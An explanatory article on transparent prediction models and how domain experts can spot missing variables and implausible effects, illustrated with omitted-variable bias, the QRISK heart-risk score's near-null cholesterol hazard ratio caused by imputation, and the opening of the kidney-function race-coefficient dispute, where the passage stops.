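# How a transparent model lets people question missing variables and test its effects against domain knowledge

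## What a transparent model shows and how it is checked

A prediction model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, whether a borrower will repay, or how much a flat will sell for. These facts are the model's inputs, also called features or predictors. A computer usually finds the rule by fitting it to past cases with known outcomes. Some rules are short enough to fit on a card, while others contain millions of numbers whose joint effect nobody can follow.

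In a transparent model, anyone can read the full list of inputs and the effect of each on the output. A black box is a model that people cannot read, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The difference matters because data cover only the cases and variables that somebody recorded. People who work in a field know more than that, such as what a drug did in trials, how a disease usually progresses, and which patients a hospital tends to admit. This domain knowledge is independent of the model, so they can use it to check a transparent model by asking what the builders left out and whether each effect makes sense.

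### From a linear score to a curve for each input

The simplest transparent model is a linear score. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, use one with three inputs to estimate a person's risk of stroke over ten years:

$$s = a + b_1 \times \text{HIV} + b_2 \times \text{smoking} + b_3 \times \text{age}$$

HIV is 1 for an infected person and 0 otherwise. Smoking is measured in packs a day, and age in decades above 40. Each $b$ is a coefficient, the amount the score changes when its input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. In an invented example, $a = -4$ and the coefficients are 0.7 for HIV, 0.5 for smoking and 0.8 for age. A 60-year-old without HIV who smokes a pack a day then scores $-4 + 0.5 + 1.6 = -1.9$.

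For a quantity such as a price, the score can itself be the prediction. A stroke either happens or does not, so the model has to turn the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression does this with the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

which makes $s$ the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. A score of −1.9 becomes a risk of 13%. If the same person had HIV, the score would be −1.2 and the risk 23%. For a 40-year-old non-smoker, HIV moves the risk from 1.8% to 3.6%. The coefficient of 0.7 doubles the odds for both people, but it adds ten percentage points to one risk and fewer than two to the other. Anyone who checks the size of an effect in a logistic model has to keep odds and risks apart.

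A linear score also forces every decade of age to add the same amount, whether it runs from 40 to 50 or from 70 to 80. A generalized additive model (GAM) drops that restriction and gives each input a curve of its own:

$$s = a + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3)$$

A plot of one such curve is called an effect graph. Because the curves add up, the graph for age shows everything that age contributes to the score, and it is the same for every person. Builders sometimes include an interaction term, $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$, for two inputs that act jointly, as when smoking does more harm at higher ages. The age curve then shows only part of age's contribution, and the reader needs the joint plot as well. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend GAMs for continuous data with at most simple interactions, and for large collections of medical records in particular.

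### Three questions for the reader

A transparent model's formula or graphs show which inputs it uses and how its output changes with each one. Judging whether those changes agree with domain knowledge takes a reader who has that knowledge. This comparison is a plausibility check, and an effect can fail it in direction (smoking lowers the risk of stroke), in size (one cigarette adds more risk than thirty years of age) or in shape (risk jumps at exactly 65 and nowhere else).

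Noticing a missing variable also takes knowledge. The stroke score above has no term for blood pressure, and nothing in the formula shows that one is missing. A doctor sees the omission at once because she knows that high blood pressure is a major cause of stroke, but a programmer may see three sensible inputs and move on. However, omitting a variable often changes the coefficients of those that remain, and that change can be calculated.

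### What a missing input does to the others

Omitted-variable bias is the distortion of an included input's coefficient when it absorbs the effect of something that the model leaves out. Suppose that an outcome $y$ really depends on two inputs:

$$y = a + bx + cz$$

The builder has no data on $z$. In the population, however, $z$ tends to move with $x$:

$$z = k + dx + e$$

Here $d$ is the slope of $z$ on $x$, and $e$ is scatter unrelated to $x$. Substituting for $z$ gives

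$$y = (a + ck) + (b + cd)x + ce$$

A regression of $y$ on $x$ alone therefore gives a slope of $b + cd$ instead of the true effect, $b$. The bias, $cd$, is nonzero only if $z$ both affects the outcome ($c \neq 0$) and has a linear relation to $x$ ($d \neq 0$).

The bias can be large enough to reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose each dose of a drug raises a patient's recovery score by 2 points, so $b = 2$, and each grade of severity lowers it by 10, so $c = -10$. Doctors give sicker patients more of the drug, and each additional dose is associated with an increase of 0.4 grades in severity, so $d = 0.4$. If the model leaves out severity, the drug's coefficient is $2 + (-10 \times 0.4) = -2$, even though the drug helps everyone who takes it.

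A pharmacologist who reads that coefficient has good reason to question its minus sign, because she knows from trials that the drug works. She asks who receives the drug, and her knowledge of hospitals leads her to the missing variable, severity.

She would have been less likely to notice the bias with other numbers. With $d = 0.1$ the slope is +1, which has the right sign but half the right size, and few readers know an effect well enough to object to that. If doctors kept the drug from the sickest patients, so that $d = -0.4$, the slope would be +6. That is three times the true effect, but a reader who expects the drug to work would probably accept it. Plausibility checks therefore tend to miss biases that agree with what readers expect.

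*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a medical example of the reversal. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. The likely reason, as in the drug example, is that doctors are keenest to vaccinate the people most at risk of flu.

The derivation above does not cover logistic regression, where omitting a variable can shift a coefficient even if that variable is uncorrelated with $x$. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example where a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, so no background variable can be related to the treatment. One such variable, $C$, ranges from −10 to 10 and strongly affects the outcome. At every value of $C$, the treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 10. It raises the probability of the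 outcome from 4.7% to 33.2% at $C = -3$, and from 88.1% to 98.7% at $C = 2$. Leaving $C$ out of the model reduces the odds ratio from 10 to about 1.6.

The two odds ratios differ because the logistic curve bends. The comparison is unbiased, since the coin toss guarantees that the two groups are alike. For most people in the example, $C$ is so high or so low that the outcome is nearly certain with or without treatment. Over the whole group, the treatment therefore raises the average probability only from 50% to about 62%, which is an odds ratio of 1.6. Both ratios are correct, because the ratio of 10 compares people with the same $C$, while the ratio of 1.6 compares the groups as wholes.

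Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, explain it as a change of scale. Logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at 3.29, so adding an input that helps predict the outcome increases the total variance and moves the coefficients further from zero. They warn against the common practice in clinical research of adding a variable and treating a change of more than 10% in the coefficient of interest as a sign of bias. In a logistic model, the change of scale alone can produce that difference. They advise choosing the variables beforehand, based on knowledge of the subject.

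For someone checking a model, the stretch in the coefficients is less alarming than a reversed sign. In the coin-toss case, the omission shrinks the coefficient toward zero but does not change its direction. However, coefficients from two logistic models with different input lists are not on the same scale, and an effect that looks too small may be sound.

### Why accuracy does not give the omission away

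A model with a wrong sign in it often still predicts well. Developers usually divide their records at random, fit the model to one part and measure its accuracy on the other. In the drug example, both parts come from the same doctors, who give more of the drug to sicker patients. As long as they keep doing so, patients on one more dose will score 2 points lower on average, and the slope of −2 will give the best straight-line prediction from the dose alone. Data on severity would make the predictions more accurate, but the test result does not show that severity is missing.

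If a manager reads the coefficient of −2 as the effect of the drug and cuts doses, each patient will lose 2 points for every dose withheld. The model's estimate also fails in a hospital that sets doses without regard to severity. There, $d$ is zero and the real slope is +2, so the estimate is wrong by 4 points per dose. Lipton illustrates the problem with a pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as safer than others because they had received more aggressive care in the training data. They would have lost that care if the hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first.

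Sometimes using a model changes the behavior of the people it scores. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, fits its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Lipton lists the applicant's debt ratio among the inputs. Applicants can improve that ratio by asking for higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, which does not make them more able to repay. The earlier association between ratio and repayment came from people who mostly weren't trying to change their ratio. Publicizing the inputs encourages people to try, which is a drawback of transparency. FICO and its competitor Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings, and both suggest guides to doing so.

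### Why a surprising coefficient is not always an error

A positive coefficient on $x$ can be read in two ways. The predictive reading is that people with a higher $x$ tend to have a higher $y$ than people who match them on every other input in the model. The causal reading is that raising $x$ will raise $y$. Fitting a model to past records guarantees at most something like the predictive reading, but most domain knowledge is causal. For example, a doctor who says that smoking causes strokes means that people would have fewer strokes if they smoked less.

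Even when a causal reading is justified, the coefficients in one model may not all measure the same kind of effect. The epidemiologists Westreich and Greenland called the mistake of assuming that they do the "Table 2 fallacy". In medical papers, Table 1 usually describes the participants and Table 2 lists the adjusted estimates for every variable in the model, which makes the estimates look as if they all mean the same thing.

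The three-input stroke score shows why they do not. Suppose that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of contracting HIV, and that all three affect stroke. With smoking and age in the model, the coefficient on HIV estimates its total effect on the log odds of stroke. The smoking coefficient estimates only a direct effect, because the model holds HIV fixed and so removes whatever part of smoking's effect runs through HIV. The age coefficient likewise excludes any effect of age that runs through smoking or HIV. The smoking coefficient may therefore seem too low compared with a published figure for the total harm of smoking, even when the model is sound. According to DAGitty's lecture notes *The Table 2 Fallacy*, the direct effect can be stronger than the total effect, weaker, or opposite in sign.

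Omitting a cause from a model can bias some coefficients and leave others valid. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured variable $U$ that affects smoking and stroke but has no other link to HIV. The HIV coefficient stays valid because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every path by which $U$ could bias it. The smoking coefficient absorbs part of $U$'s effect, as in the derivation above. The age coefficient is also biased, even though age and $U$ are unrelated in the population, because both influence smoking. Among people who smoke the same amount, those whose age makes that amount of smoking unusual are more likely to have a high $U$, so holding smoking fixed links age to $U$. Identifying which coefficients are still valid requires a causal diagram drawn from outside knowledge.

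In epidemiology, *Reflection on modern methods* concludes from this that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and says the coefficients of the adjustment variables are not worth reporting. That is sensible advice for a study of one exposure, but a prediction model has no main exposure, and its coefficients matter to the people it scores whether or not they have a clear causal meaning. A surprising coefficient in such a model is a reason to investigate. The investigator has to work out what the model holds fixed before comparing the coefficient with textbook knowledge.

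### Running the whole model and reading its parts

"Transparent" can refer to several properties, and a model may have some without the others. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. He also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, for example, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

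*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a five-line card for predicting rearrest. The card is about as easy to work through by hand as a model can be, and a learning algorithm chose both its items and their points.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | +1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrest for a local ordinance offence | +1 |
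| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of −1 corresponds to an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years of release, a total of 1 to 50.0%, and a total of 2 to 73.1%. Anyone can calculate a total in their head, and doing so shows how the lines combine, which is easy to miss when reading them one at a time. The line for five prior arrests adds one point, but a person with five arrests also meets the condition for two, so both lines count toward the total.

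Large models can lose this property and still be decomposable. No one can work through a GAM with fifty curves in their head, but a specialist can still judge the curve for blood pressure on its own. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the GAM as an example of a model that mostly satisfies decomposability. This is enough to check whether single effects are plausible, but not to find two inputs that overlap, like the arrest lines on the card, or two that cancel out.

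Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature. A linear model with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also fail when the inputs have no plain meaning. Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work from nearly raw data, and a domain expert cannot check a coefficient on an input that nobody can interpret. Experiments are needed to find out how much people notice in a model they can read.

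### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes, and the reply

Many developers keep a black-box model and add a post hoc explanation, which is a description of the model's behaviour produced by a separate method after training. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions they should build a transparent model from the start.

Rudin's central point is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and users do not know where. If it matched the black box everywhere, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. It may also reach the same predictions from different inputs. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because race correlates with both in her data, an explanation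 model could reproduce the predictions quite well with a rule about race, and a judge who read it would wrongly believe that the system uses race. An explanation that lists the wrong inputs is worse than none for anyone who wants to know which variables are missing. Staff also have two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, though developers usually defend black boxes as more accurate. She draws on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the records went back to the 1890s. The algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and false assumptions about the data, and fitting again. This evidence comes from one project,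 described by a participant, but Rudin and colleagues report the same general pattern for data in tables. They grant that neural networks currently have the advantage on raw data such as images and sound, but argue that designers can make those networks interpretable too.

The best reply to Rudin does not defend explanation models at all. A black box can be probed: hold every fact about one patient fixed, move age from 40 to 80, and record what comes out. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned this into a standard tool, the individual conditional expectation plot, with one curve per person. If $f$ is the black box and $x_B^{(j)}$ stands for all the other inputs of person $j$, the curve is

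$$f^{(j)}(x) = f(x,\, x_B^{(j)})$$

Averaging these curves over everybody gives the older partial dependence plot. Goldstein and colleagues introduced the individual curves because the average can hide interactions. If a treatment raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the rest, the average is a flat line, and a reader would conclude that the treatment makes no difference.

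Probing avoids much of the fidelity objection, since each point on a curve is an actual output of the black box, not a second model's imitation of it. A cardiologist can check such a curve against what she knows, much as she would a GAM's effect graph. But if a GAM has no interaction terms, one graph shows an input's whole contribution to the score, whereas a black box's curve may differ from person to person, so even a thousand plausible curves do not rule out an implausible one for the next patient. Changing one input alone can also describe people who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of smoking. The prober also needs the list of inputs and permission to run the model, and the owner of a secret model may grant neither.

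The case for relying on explanations is weaker still when the model's owner has a stake in the outcome. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) finds that explanations of standard algorithms, even on simple datasets, are ambiguous in a way that cannot be resolved, even in principle, so the person who receives them has no firm ground for contesting them. According to the paper, much of this criticism probably does not apply to simple transparent models. To check for discrimination, it recommends testing the decisions directly.

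Other replies concern what would be lost by giving up black boxes. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not, and holds that transparent models cannot adequately capture many real problems. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) points out that human experts also explain their judgements after the fact, and that the sciences manage the resulting biases without dismissing the experts. It argues that explanations should have stated limits and be supported by empirical tests. The comparison with experts is partly fair, but a patient can ask a doctor a follow-up question, and the evidence on how people use machine explanations is not encouraging. Although *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) supports such explanations, it reports a finding that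 they failed to reduce users' over-reliance on automated advice and in some cases increased it.

The two camps are closer on policy than their titles suggest. Rudin's proposed rule would bar a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where a transparent model performs equally well, so the doctors' argument still holds wherever the black box does better. That has to be tested task by task, and Rudin complains that most developers never try. Those who do often end up with several equally accurate transparent models. In *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, the statistics blogger Jessica quotes her co-blogger Keith, who says that the data scientist sees little reason to prefer one of these models, while domain experts may easily pick out the ones less likely to hold up on new data.

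## QRISK: a heart-risk score in which cholesterol did not matter

British general practitioners use a risk score to decide which healthy patients to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The long-established equation came from Framingham, Massachusetts, and overestimated risk in British patients. In *Derivation and validation of QRISK, a new cardiovascular disease risk score* (2007), Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues built a British alternative from the records of 1.28 million patients aged 35 to 74 who had no diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start. The score predicted the risk of a first diagnosis of coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke").

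QRISK has nine inputs: age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure, body mass index, family history of early heart disease, the deprivation of the patient's area, treatment for high blood pressure, and the ratio of total cholesterol to high-density lipoprotein (HDL, or "good") cholesterol. The developers tested the score on 610,000 patients from other practices. QRISK overpredicted their ten-year risk by 0.4%, compared with 35% for Framingham and 36% for ASSIGN, a new Scottish score.

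The *BMJ* published the paper online on 5 July 2007. By the end of the month, readers had noticed that the model made almost no use of cholesterol.

### What a hazard ratio of 1.001 means

They noticed it in the hazard ratios. A hazard is the rate at which people who have stayed healthy so far fall ill, for example 10 per 1,000 a year. An input's hazard ratio is the factor by which one more unit of that input multiplies the rate while the other inputs stay fixed. QRISK uses a standard method called Cox regression, in which the hazard at time $t$ is

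$$h(t) = h_0(t) \times e^{b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the hazard for a reference patient, and the exponent is a linear score like the one for stroke above. Each one-unit increase in the first input multiplies the hazard by $e^{b_1}$, called the hazard ratio, so a ratio of 1 means the input has no effect.

In a rapid response, a reader's letter posted on the *BMJ* website, correspondents questioned the result for the cholesterol ratio in *Derivation and validation of QRISK*. Its hazard ratio was 1.001 per unit for both men and women, and both confidence intervals included 1. The correspondents called this "completely inconsistent with numerous previous studies". They calculated that a rise in the cholesterol ratio from 2 to 10, a very large difference between patients, would multiply the hazard by only 1.005. The published figure of 1.001 gives 1.008, and an unrounded value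 such as 1.0006 would give 1.005, but the effect is trivial in both cases.

The developers later reported that the hazard ratio was 1.20 for women and 1.25 for men when they used only patients with complete records.

| Analysis | Hazard ratio per unit | Effect of a rise from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| As published, women and men | 1.001 | 1.008 times the hazard |
| Complete records, women | 1.20 | 4.3 times |
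| Complete records, men | 1.25 | 6.0 times |

The difference can decide whether a patient is offered a statin. Suppose two men are alike except for their cholesterol ratios. The first has a ratio of 4.5, about the average for British men, and a ten-year risk of 12%. The second has a ratio of 7.5. His risk is also 12% with the published hazard ratio, but $1 - 0.88^{1.25^3}$, or 22%, with the complete-record value. The national threshold for offering a statin was 20% at the time, so he would not have been offered one based on the published model.

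In their reply, the developers wrote that they wanted a tool for allocating prevention fairly and were not trying to explain what causes heart disease. That aim would justify a coefficient that predicts well without matching a causal effect, but not the 1.001 for the cholesterol ratio, because the ratio clearly predicted disease among their own patients with complete records.

### Two suspects: statins and missing measurements

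Anyone who knew the field could see that the number was wrong, but the table of hazard ratios did not show why. The correspondents suspected two causes.

One possible explanation was that the model had no input for statins. Doctors give statins to people at high risk, and the drugs lower their cholesterol. A patient on a statin can therefore have a healthy cholesterol ratio and still be more likely than average to have a heart attack. With enough such patients in the data, omitted-variable bias would make cholesterol's effect look smaller than it is.

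The other suspicion was about gaps in the records. About 70% of the patients had no recorded cholesterol ratio, and the developers had filled in the missing values by computer.

The developers' rapid response settles the first question fairly well. Only 14,005 of the 1,283,174 patients were already taking statins when they entered the study, and the new analysis removed them. Another 118,009 started later, mostly towards the end, so patients were on statins for only about 3% of the total time observed. When the developers also adjusted for statin use as it changed over time, the hazard ratios for cholesterol barely changed. They preferred the model without this adjustment because it is unclear how a doctor could apply the adjusted model to a patient whose future prescriptions are unknown.

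Dropping every patient with a missing value, the simplest way to handle the gaps, would have thrown away most of the data, and the remaining patients would not have been typical. According to the letter on cholesterol, the ten-year risk was 4.0% for women and 4.9% for men with a recorded cholesterol ratio, compared with 7.9% and 10.9% for those without one.

The developers chose multiple imputation instead. The computer makes several copies of the dataset and, in each copy, fills every gap with a new random draw from the values that would fit the patient's other records. The statistician fits the model to every copy and averages the results. The differences between the results show how much uncertainty the missing values cause.

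### How the filling erased the effect

Sterne, White and colleagues, in *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research*, give two main reasons for the near-null result. The first is that the developers filled in the missing cholesterol values without taking into account whether each patient had gone on to develop cardiovascular disease.

An invented example shows why this matters. Of 10,000 people, half have high cholesterol and half have low. Over ten years, 12% of the high-cholesterol group and 6% of the low-cholesterol group have a heart attack, so high cholesterol doubles the risk. Someone then erases the cholesterol values of 70% of each group and replaces each one with "high" or "low" by tossing a coin.

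Among the people with coin-toss values, cholesterol has nothing to do with heart attacks, and both groups have a risk of 9%. The full dataset mixes these people with the 30% whose values are real:

$$\text{high: } 0.3 \times 12\% + 0.7 \times 9\% = 9.9\%$$

$$\text{low: } 0.3 \times 6\% + 0.7 \times 9\% = 8.1\%$$

The risk ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.2. Real imputation guesses cholesterol more accurately than a coin toss because it uses age, blood pressure and other inputs. But the risk model already includes those inputs, and once it has adjusted for them, the guess adds no more information than a coin toss would.

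Using the outcome to fill in the missing values fixes this. Among people whose cholesterol was recorded, two thirds of those who had a heart attack have high cholesterol. The computer therefore gives a high value to about two thirds of the heart-attack patients with missing values and to slightly under half of the others with missing values, which preserves the risk ratio of 2.

Using heart attacks to fill in missing cholesterol values, and then using cholesterol to predict heart attacks, is not circular, because the filled values only carry over the association already present in the real ones. If there were no association among people with real measurements, the imputation would not create one among the rest. Leaving heart attacks out of the imputation amounts to assuming that there is no association among people with missing values.

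This fault alone probably does not explain a hazard ratio as low as 1.001. In a simple linear model with values missing at random, filling them in without using the outcome shrinks a coefficient in proportion to the share of values that were recorded. If QRISK's coefficients had shrunk to 30% of their size, the hazard ratios would have been about 1.06 for women and 1.07 for men. A reader might have accepted effects that weak.

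The second reason that Sterne and colleagues give could explain the rest of the error. The computer filled in total cholesterol and HDL separately and then divided one by the other, which produced some extreme ratios. A man with total cholesterol of 5.7 and HDL of 1.3 has a ratio of 4.4. If his HDL is missing and the computer fills in 0.1, the ratio becomes 57. With a hazard ratio of 1.25 per unit, his predicted hazard would be more than 100,000 times his hazard at the true ratio. Patients with such invented ratios fell ill at ordinary rates, so the regression could only fit them by moving the hazard ratio close to 1.

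Multiple imputation also assumes that the missing values can be predicted, apart from random variation, from what the records contain. Nobody can confirm this from the data. Doctors decide whose cholesterol to measure, and they may have reasons they never write down. Sterne and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the complete-record results beside the imputed ones and to try to explain any important difference. They searched four general medical journals and found that only 7 of the 59 articles using the method between 2002 and 2007 had reported both sets of results in full. For QRISK, that comparison would have shown 1.001 beside 1.20 and 1.25.

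### Why the accuracy tests had not caught it

The developers posted their correction by 8 August, about a month after publication. They added more information to the imputation, including diagnoses of high blood pressure, new cases of diabetes, and the number of prescriptions each patient had received for aspirin, statins and blood pressure drugs. The hazard ratios for cholesterol rose to what the developers called "more biologically plausible values". In QRISK2, which followed in 2008, the ratios were 1.17 for women and 1.19 for men.

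The correction hardly changed the model's measured accuracy. The developers reported that calibration (the agreement between predicted and observed risk) and the predictions by age, sex and deprivation were very similar to those in the original analysis. The faulty model had been out by only 0.4% overall, and no one could have traced the fault to cholesterol from that figure.

A calibration check can fail to reveal that a model ignores cholesterol, partly because it compares averages over large groups. Such a model overestimates risk for people with a good cholesterol ratio and underestimates it for people with a bad one. In a group of many thousands, the two errors largely cancel.

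The test data had the same gaps. The developers gave each patient without a recorded cholesterol ratio the average for that patient's age band and sex. For about seven patients in ten, the input therefore added no information beyond age and sex, and even a perfect coefficient could not have helped tell them apart. The correspondents who questioned the 1.001 argued that a score in which cholesterol hardly counts could do well in such a population, and that nobody knew how it would do for people whose cholesterol had been measured. Cholesterol was in effect an omitted variable, even though it was on the list of inputs, and the correspondents suspected that body mass index and deprivation had gained importance at its expense.

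Two other correspondents, McManus and Mant, concluded from this that QRISK was excellent for practices searching their records for people to invite for a check-up, because that task needs a score that copes with missing data. They did not think it had been shown to be better when a doctor has the patient in the room and can measure everything, and they suspected that even the revised model gave cholesterol too little weight.

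Independent testing took longer, because the developers had published the hazard ratios but not the full equation. The hazard ratios showed that cholesterol had no effect, but nobody outside the team could calculate a patient's risk from them. The developers gave two Oxford statisticians full access for a test that the Department of Health commissioned. In *An independent external validation and evaluation of QRISK cardiovascular risk prediction* (2009), Collins and Altman applied the revised score to 1.07 million patients from another database, THIN. QRISK underpredicted risk by 13% for men and 10% for women, while Framingham overpredicted it by 32% and 10%. They also mention an unpublished report that had failed to reproduce QRISK's earlier results on the same database because it used an incorrectly specified model. A public equation would have made that mistake easier to avoid.

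This is good evidence that QRISK suited British patients better than Framingham did, but weaker evidence about cholesterol, because HDL was missing for about 71% of the THIN patients and Collins and Altman also filled the gaps in the cholesterol ratio with averages by age and sex. *Bespoke cohort studies needed*, a letter in reply, questioned those averages and called it premature to adopt QRISK. A reader raised the missing measurements again when Collins and Altman tested QRISK2. Collins and Altman (2012) replied in *Updated version of QRISK2* that more than 400,000 of their patients had complete data.

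### Inputs that readers asked for

The published list of inputs also prompted a letter about a missing variable, the waist-to-hip ratio. In an Australian survey that followed people for 11 years, a rise of one standard deviation in that ratio multiplied men's hazard of cardiovascular death by 1.63, compared with 1.23 for body mass index. QRISK includes body mass index but not waist-to-hip ratio. The correspondent wondered which of the other hazard ratios would shrink if a model included it.

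Another letter was about lifetime smoking. QRISK records whether a patient smokes now, so it treats someone who has just started smoking the same as someone who has smoked for forty years. The letter used data on 3,350 people aged 50 to 75 in an aspirin trial. The share who smoked rose from 13% in the least deprived fifth of areas to 36% in the most deprived. Among the smokers, average lifetime exposure also rose, from 30 to 34 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year). Of two people QRISK counts as smokers, the one from the poorer area has therefore probably smoked somewhat more.

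That letter argued for keeping deprivation in the model because it partly stands in for the smoking that the records miss. It did not treat this omission as a fault in QRISK. Using deprivation this way makes sense for prediction, but it also means that the hazard ratio for deprivation should not be read as the harm done by living in a poor area. The gap of four pack-years is small, so smoking history can account for only part of that hazard ratio.

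The developers answered the letters about statins in detail but did not mention waist measurement or lifetime smoking, probably because they built QRISK from what general practices routinely record. A variable that doctors rarely enter cannot help much, however well it predicts disease in a research study. Readers can see from the list of inputs what is missing, but adding it may require collecting new data.

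### The same accuracy with different risks for each patient

Twelve years later, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) measured how much such choices matter to individual patients. Their paper, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used the records of 3.86 million patients in English general practice. (The abstract gives 3,792,474, which looks like a slip, because it is also their estimate of how many people would change category.) They built model A with the inputs of QRISK2, then added information in stages. The table covers patients whose risk under model A was 9% to 10%, just below the current statin threshold of 10%, and gives the range that contains the middle 95% of their new risks.

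| Model | What it adds | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | The further inputs of QRISK3 | 8.0–13.5% | 8.4–11.8% |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, an enlarged heart chamber, recent use of health care | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% |
| D | Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 5.5–13.2% |
| E | Region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 5.1–13.7% |
| F | Imputed draws in place of averages for patients' missing values | 4.4–16.3% | 4.6–15.8% |

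This is hard to see from the usual confidence interval. For women in this group, model A's average interval ran from 9.1% to 9.9%. It is also hard to see from the standard accuracy measure, Harrell's C, which rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 for women and from 0.84 to 0.85 for men. Much like the AUC, Harrell's C is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk falls ill sooner.

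Calendar year made the largest difference. With the other inputs fixed, the hazard fell by about 4% a year, so a patient assessed in 2015 had about half the hazard of an identical patient in 1998. A model without the year gives both patients the same risk. It can be right on average over the whole period and still overestimate the risk of people assessed at the end.

This omission is harder to spot than a missing effect of cholesterol. The hazard ratios in model B generally agreed with those published for QRISK3, and no line in the table looks wrong. A reader would have to know that cardiovascular disease had been declining and then ask whether the model allowed for it. Epidemiologists knew about the decline, and Pate and colleagues cite a national study in which hospital admissions for heart attack fell by 5% a year between 2002 and 2010.

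They estimated that model A would put 6.65 million people in England at or above the 10% threshold, and that 57% of them, about 3.8 million, would fall below it under model F. Fewer than 3.8 million may have been taking statins they did not need, because not everyone above the threshold takes one and part of the decline in disease rates may come from changes in how practices record disease. Wider statin use could also have lowered the rates, so the team looked only at statin users and found that their rates had fallen by about 6% a year. QRISK's developers reduce the problem by refitting their model to newer data every year, but those data still cover many years with different rates.

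Pate and colleagues also do not recommend adding every variable they tried. They suspect that some of the small gains in accuracy came from overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its own data. They could not test diet or exercise because medical practices do not routinely record them, so their ranges probably understate the uncertainty about a patient's risk.

### The versions since 2007

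Later versions added several conditions that a doctor might have noticed were missing from the original list. QRISK2 added ethnicity, diabetes, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), chronic kidney disease and rheumatoid arthritis. QRISK3, from 2017, also includes migraine, lupus, severe mental illness, erectile dysfunction, corticosteroids, atypical antipsychotic drugs, milder kidney disease and the variability of a patient's blood pressure. The developers also considered HIV. According to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, it was associated with a 25% higher risk in women and 17% in men, but neither result met their test of statistical significance, so they left it out.

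The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's treatment guidelines, has recommended QRISK3 since its 2023 update. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* explained in 2024 that practices may still need QRISK2 until their software suppliers switch. Researchers are still looking for missing inputs. In August 2025, *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* tested QRISK3 on women who had given birth and extended it with information about their pregnancies.

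That study also followed the score's rules for gaps in a patient's record. If nobody has measured a woman's cholesterol, the score uses a value based on her age and sex. If her record doesn't mention smoking, she counts as a non-smoker, and any unrecorded disease counts as absent. The hazard ratio for cholesterol is now plausible, but her cholesterol can't set her score apart from those of other women her age until someone measures it.

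## Kidney function equations: the dispute over the race coefficient

The dispute in American kidney medicine was about a variable that an equation's developers had included, whereas readers of QRISK had asked about variables that were left out. The equation, which was published in 2009 and which guidelines later recommended, estimated how well a patient's kidneys worked and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Anyone could find this factor in the published formula and ask what it was for.

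### Estimating filtration from a blood test

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter out of the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. To measure it, a doctor injects a substance such as iothalamate and tracks how quickly the kidneys clear it. That is too cumbersome for routine care, so laboratories estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. When filtration slows, creatinine builds up. But creatinine levels also vary for reasons unrelated to the kidneys, mainly differences in muscle mass.

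The 2009 equation came from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), an American research group. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is

$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159 \text{ [if Black]}$$

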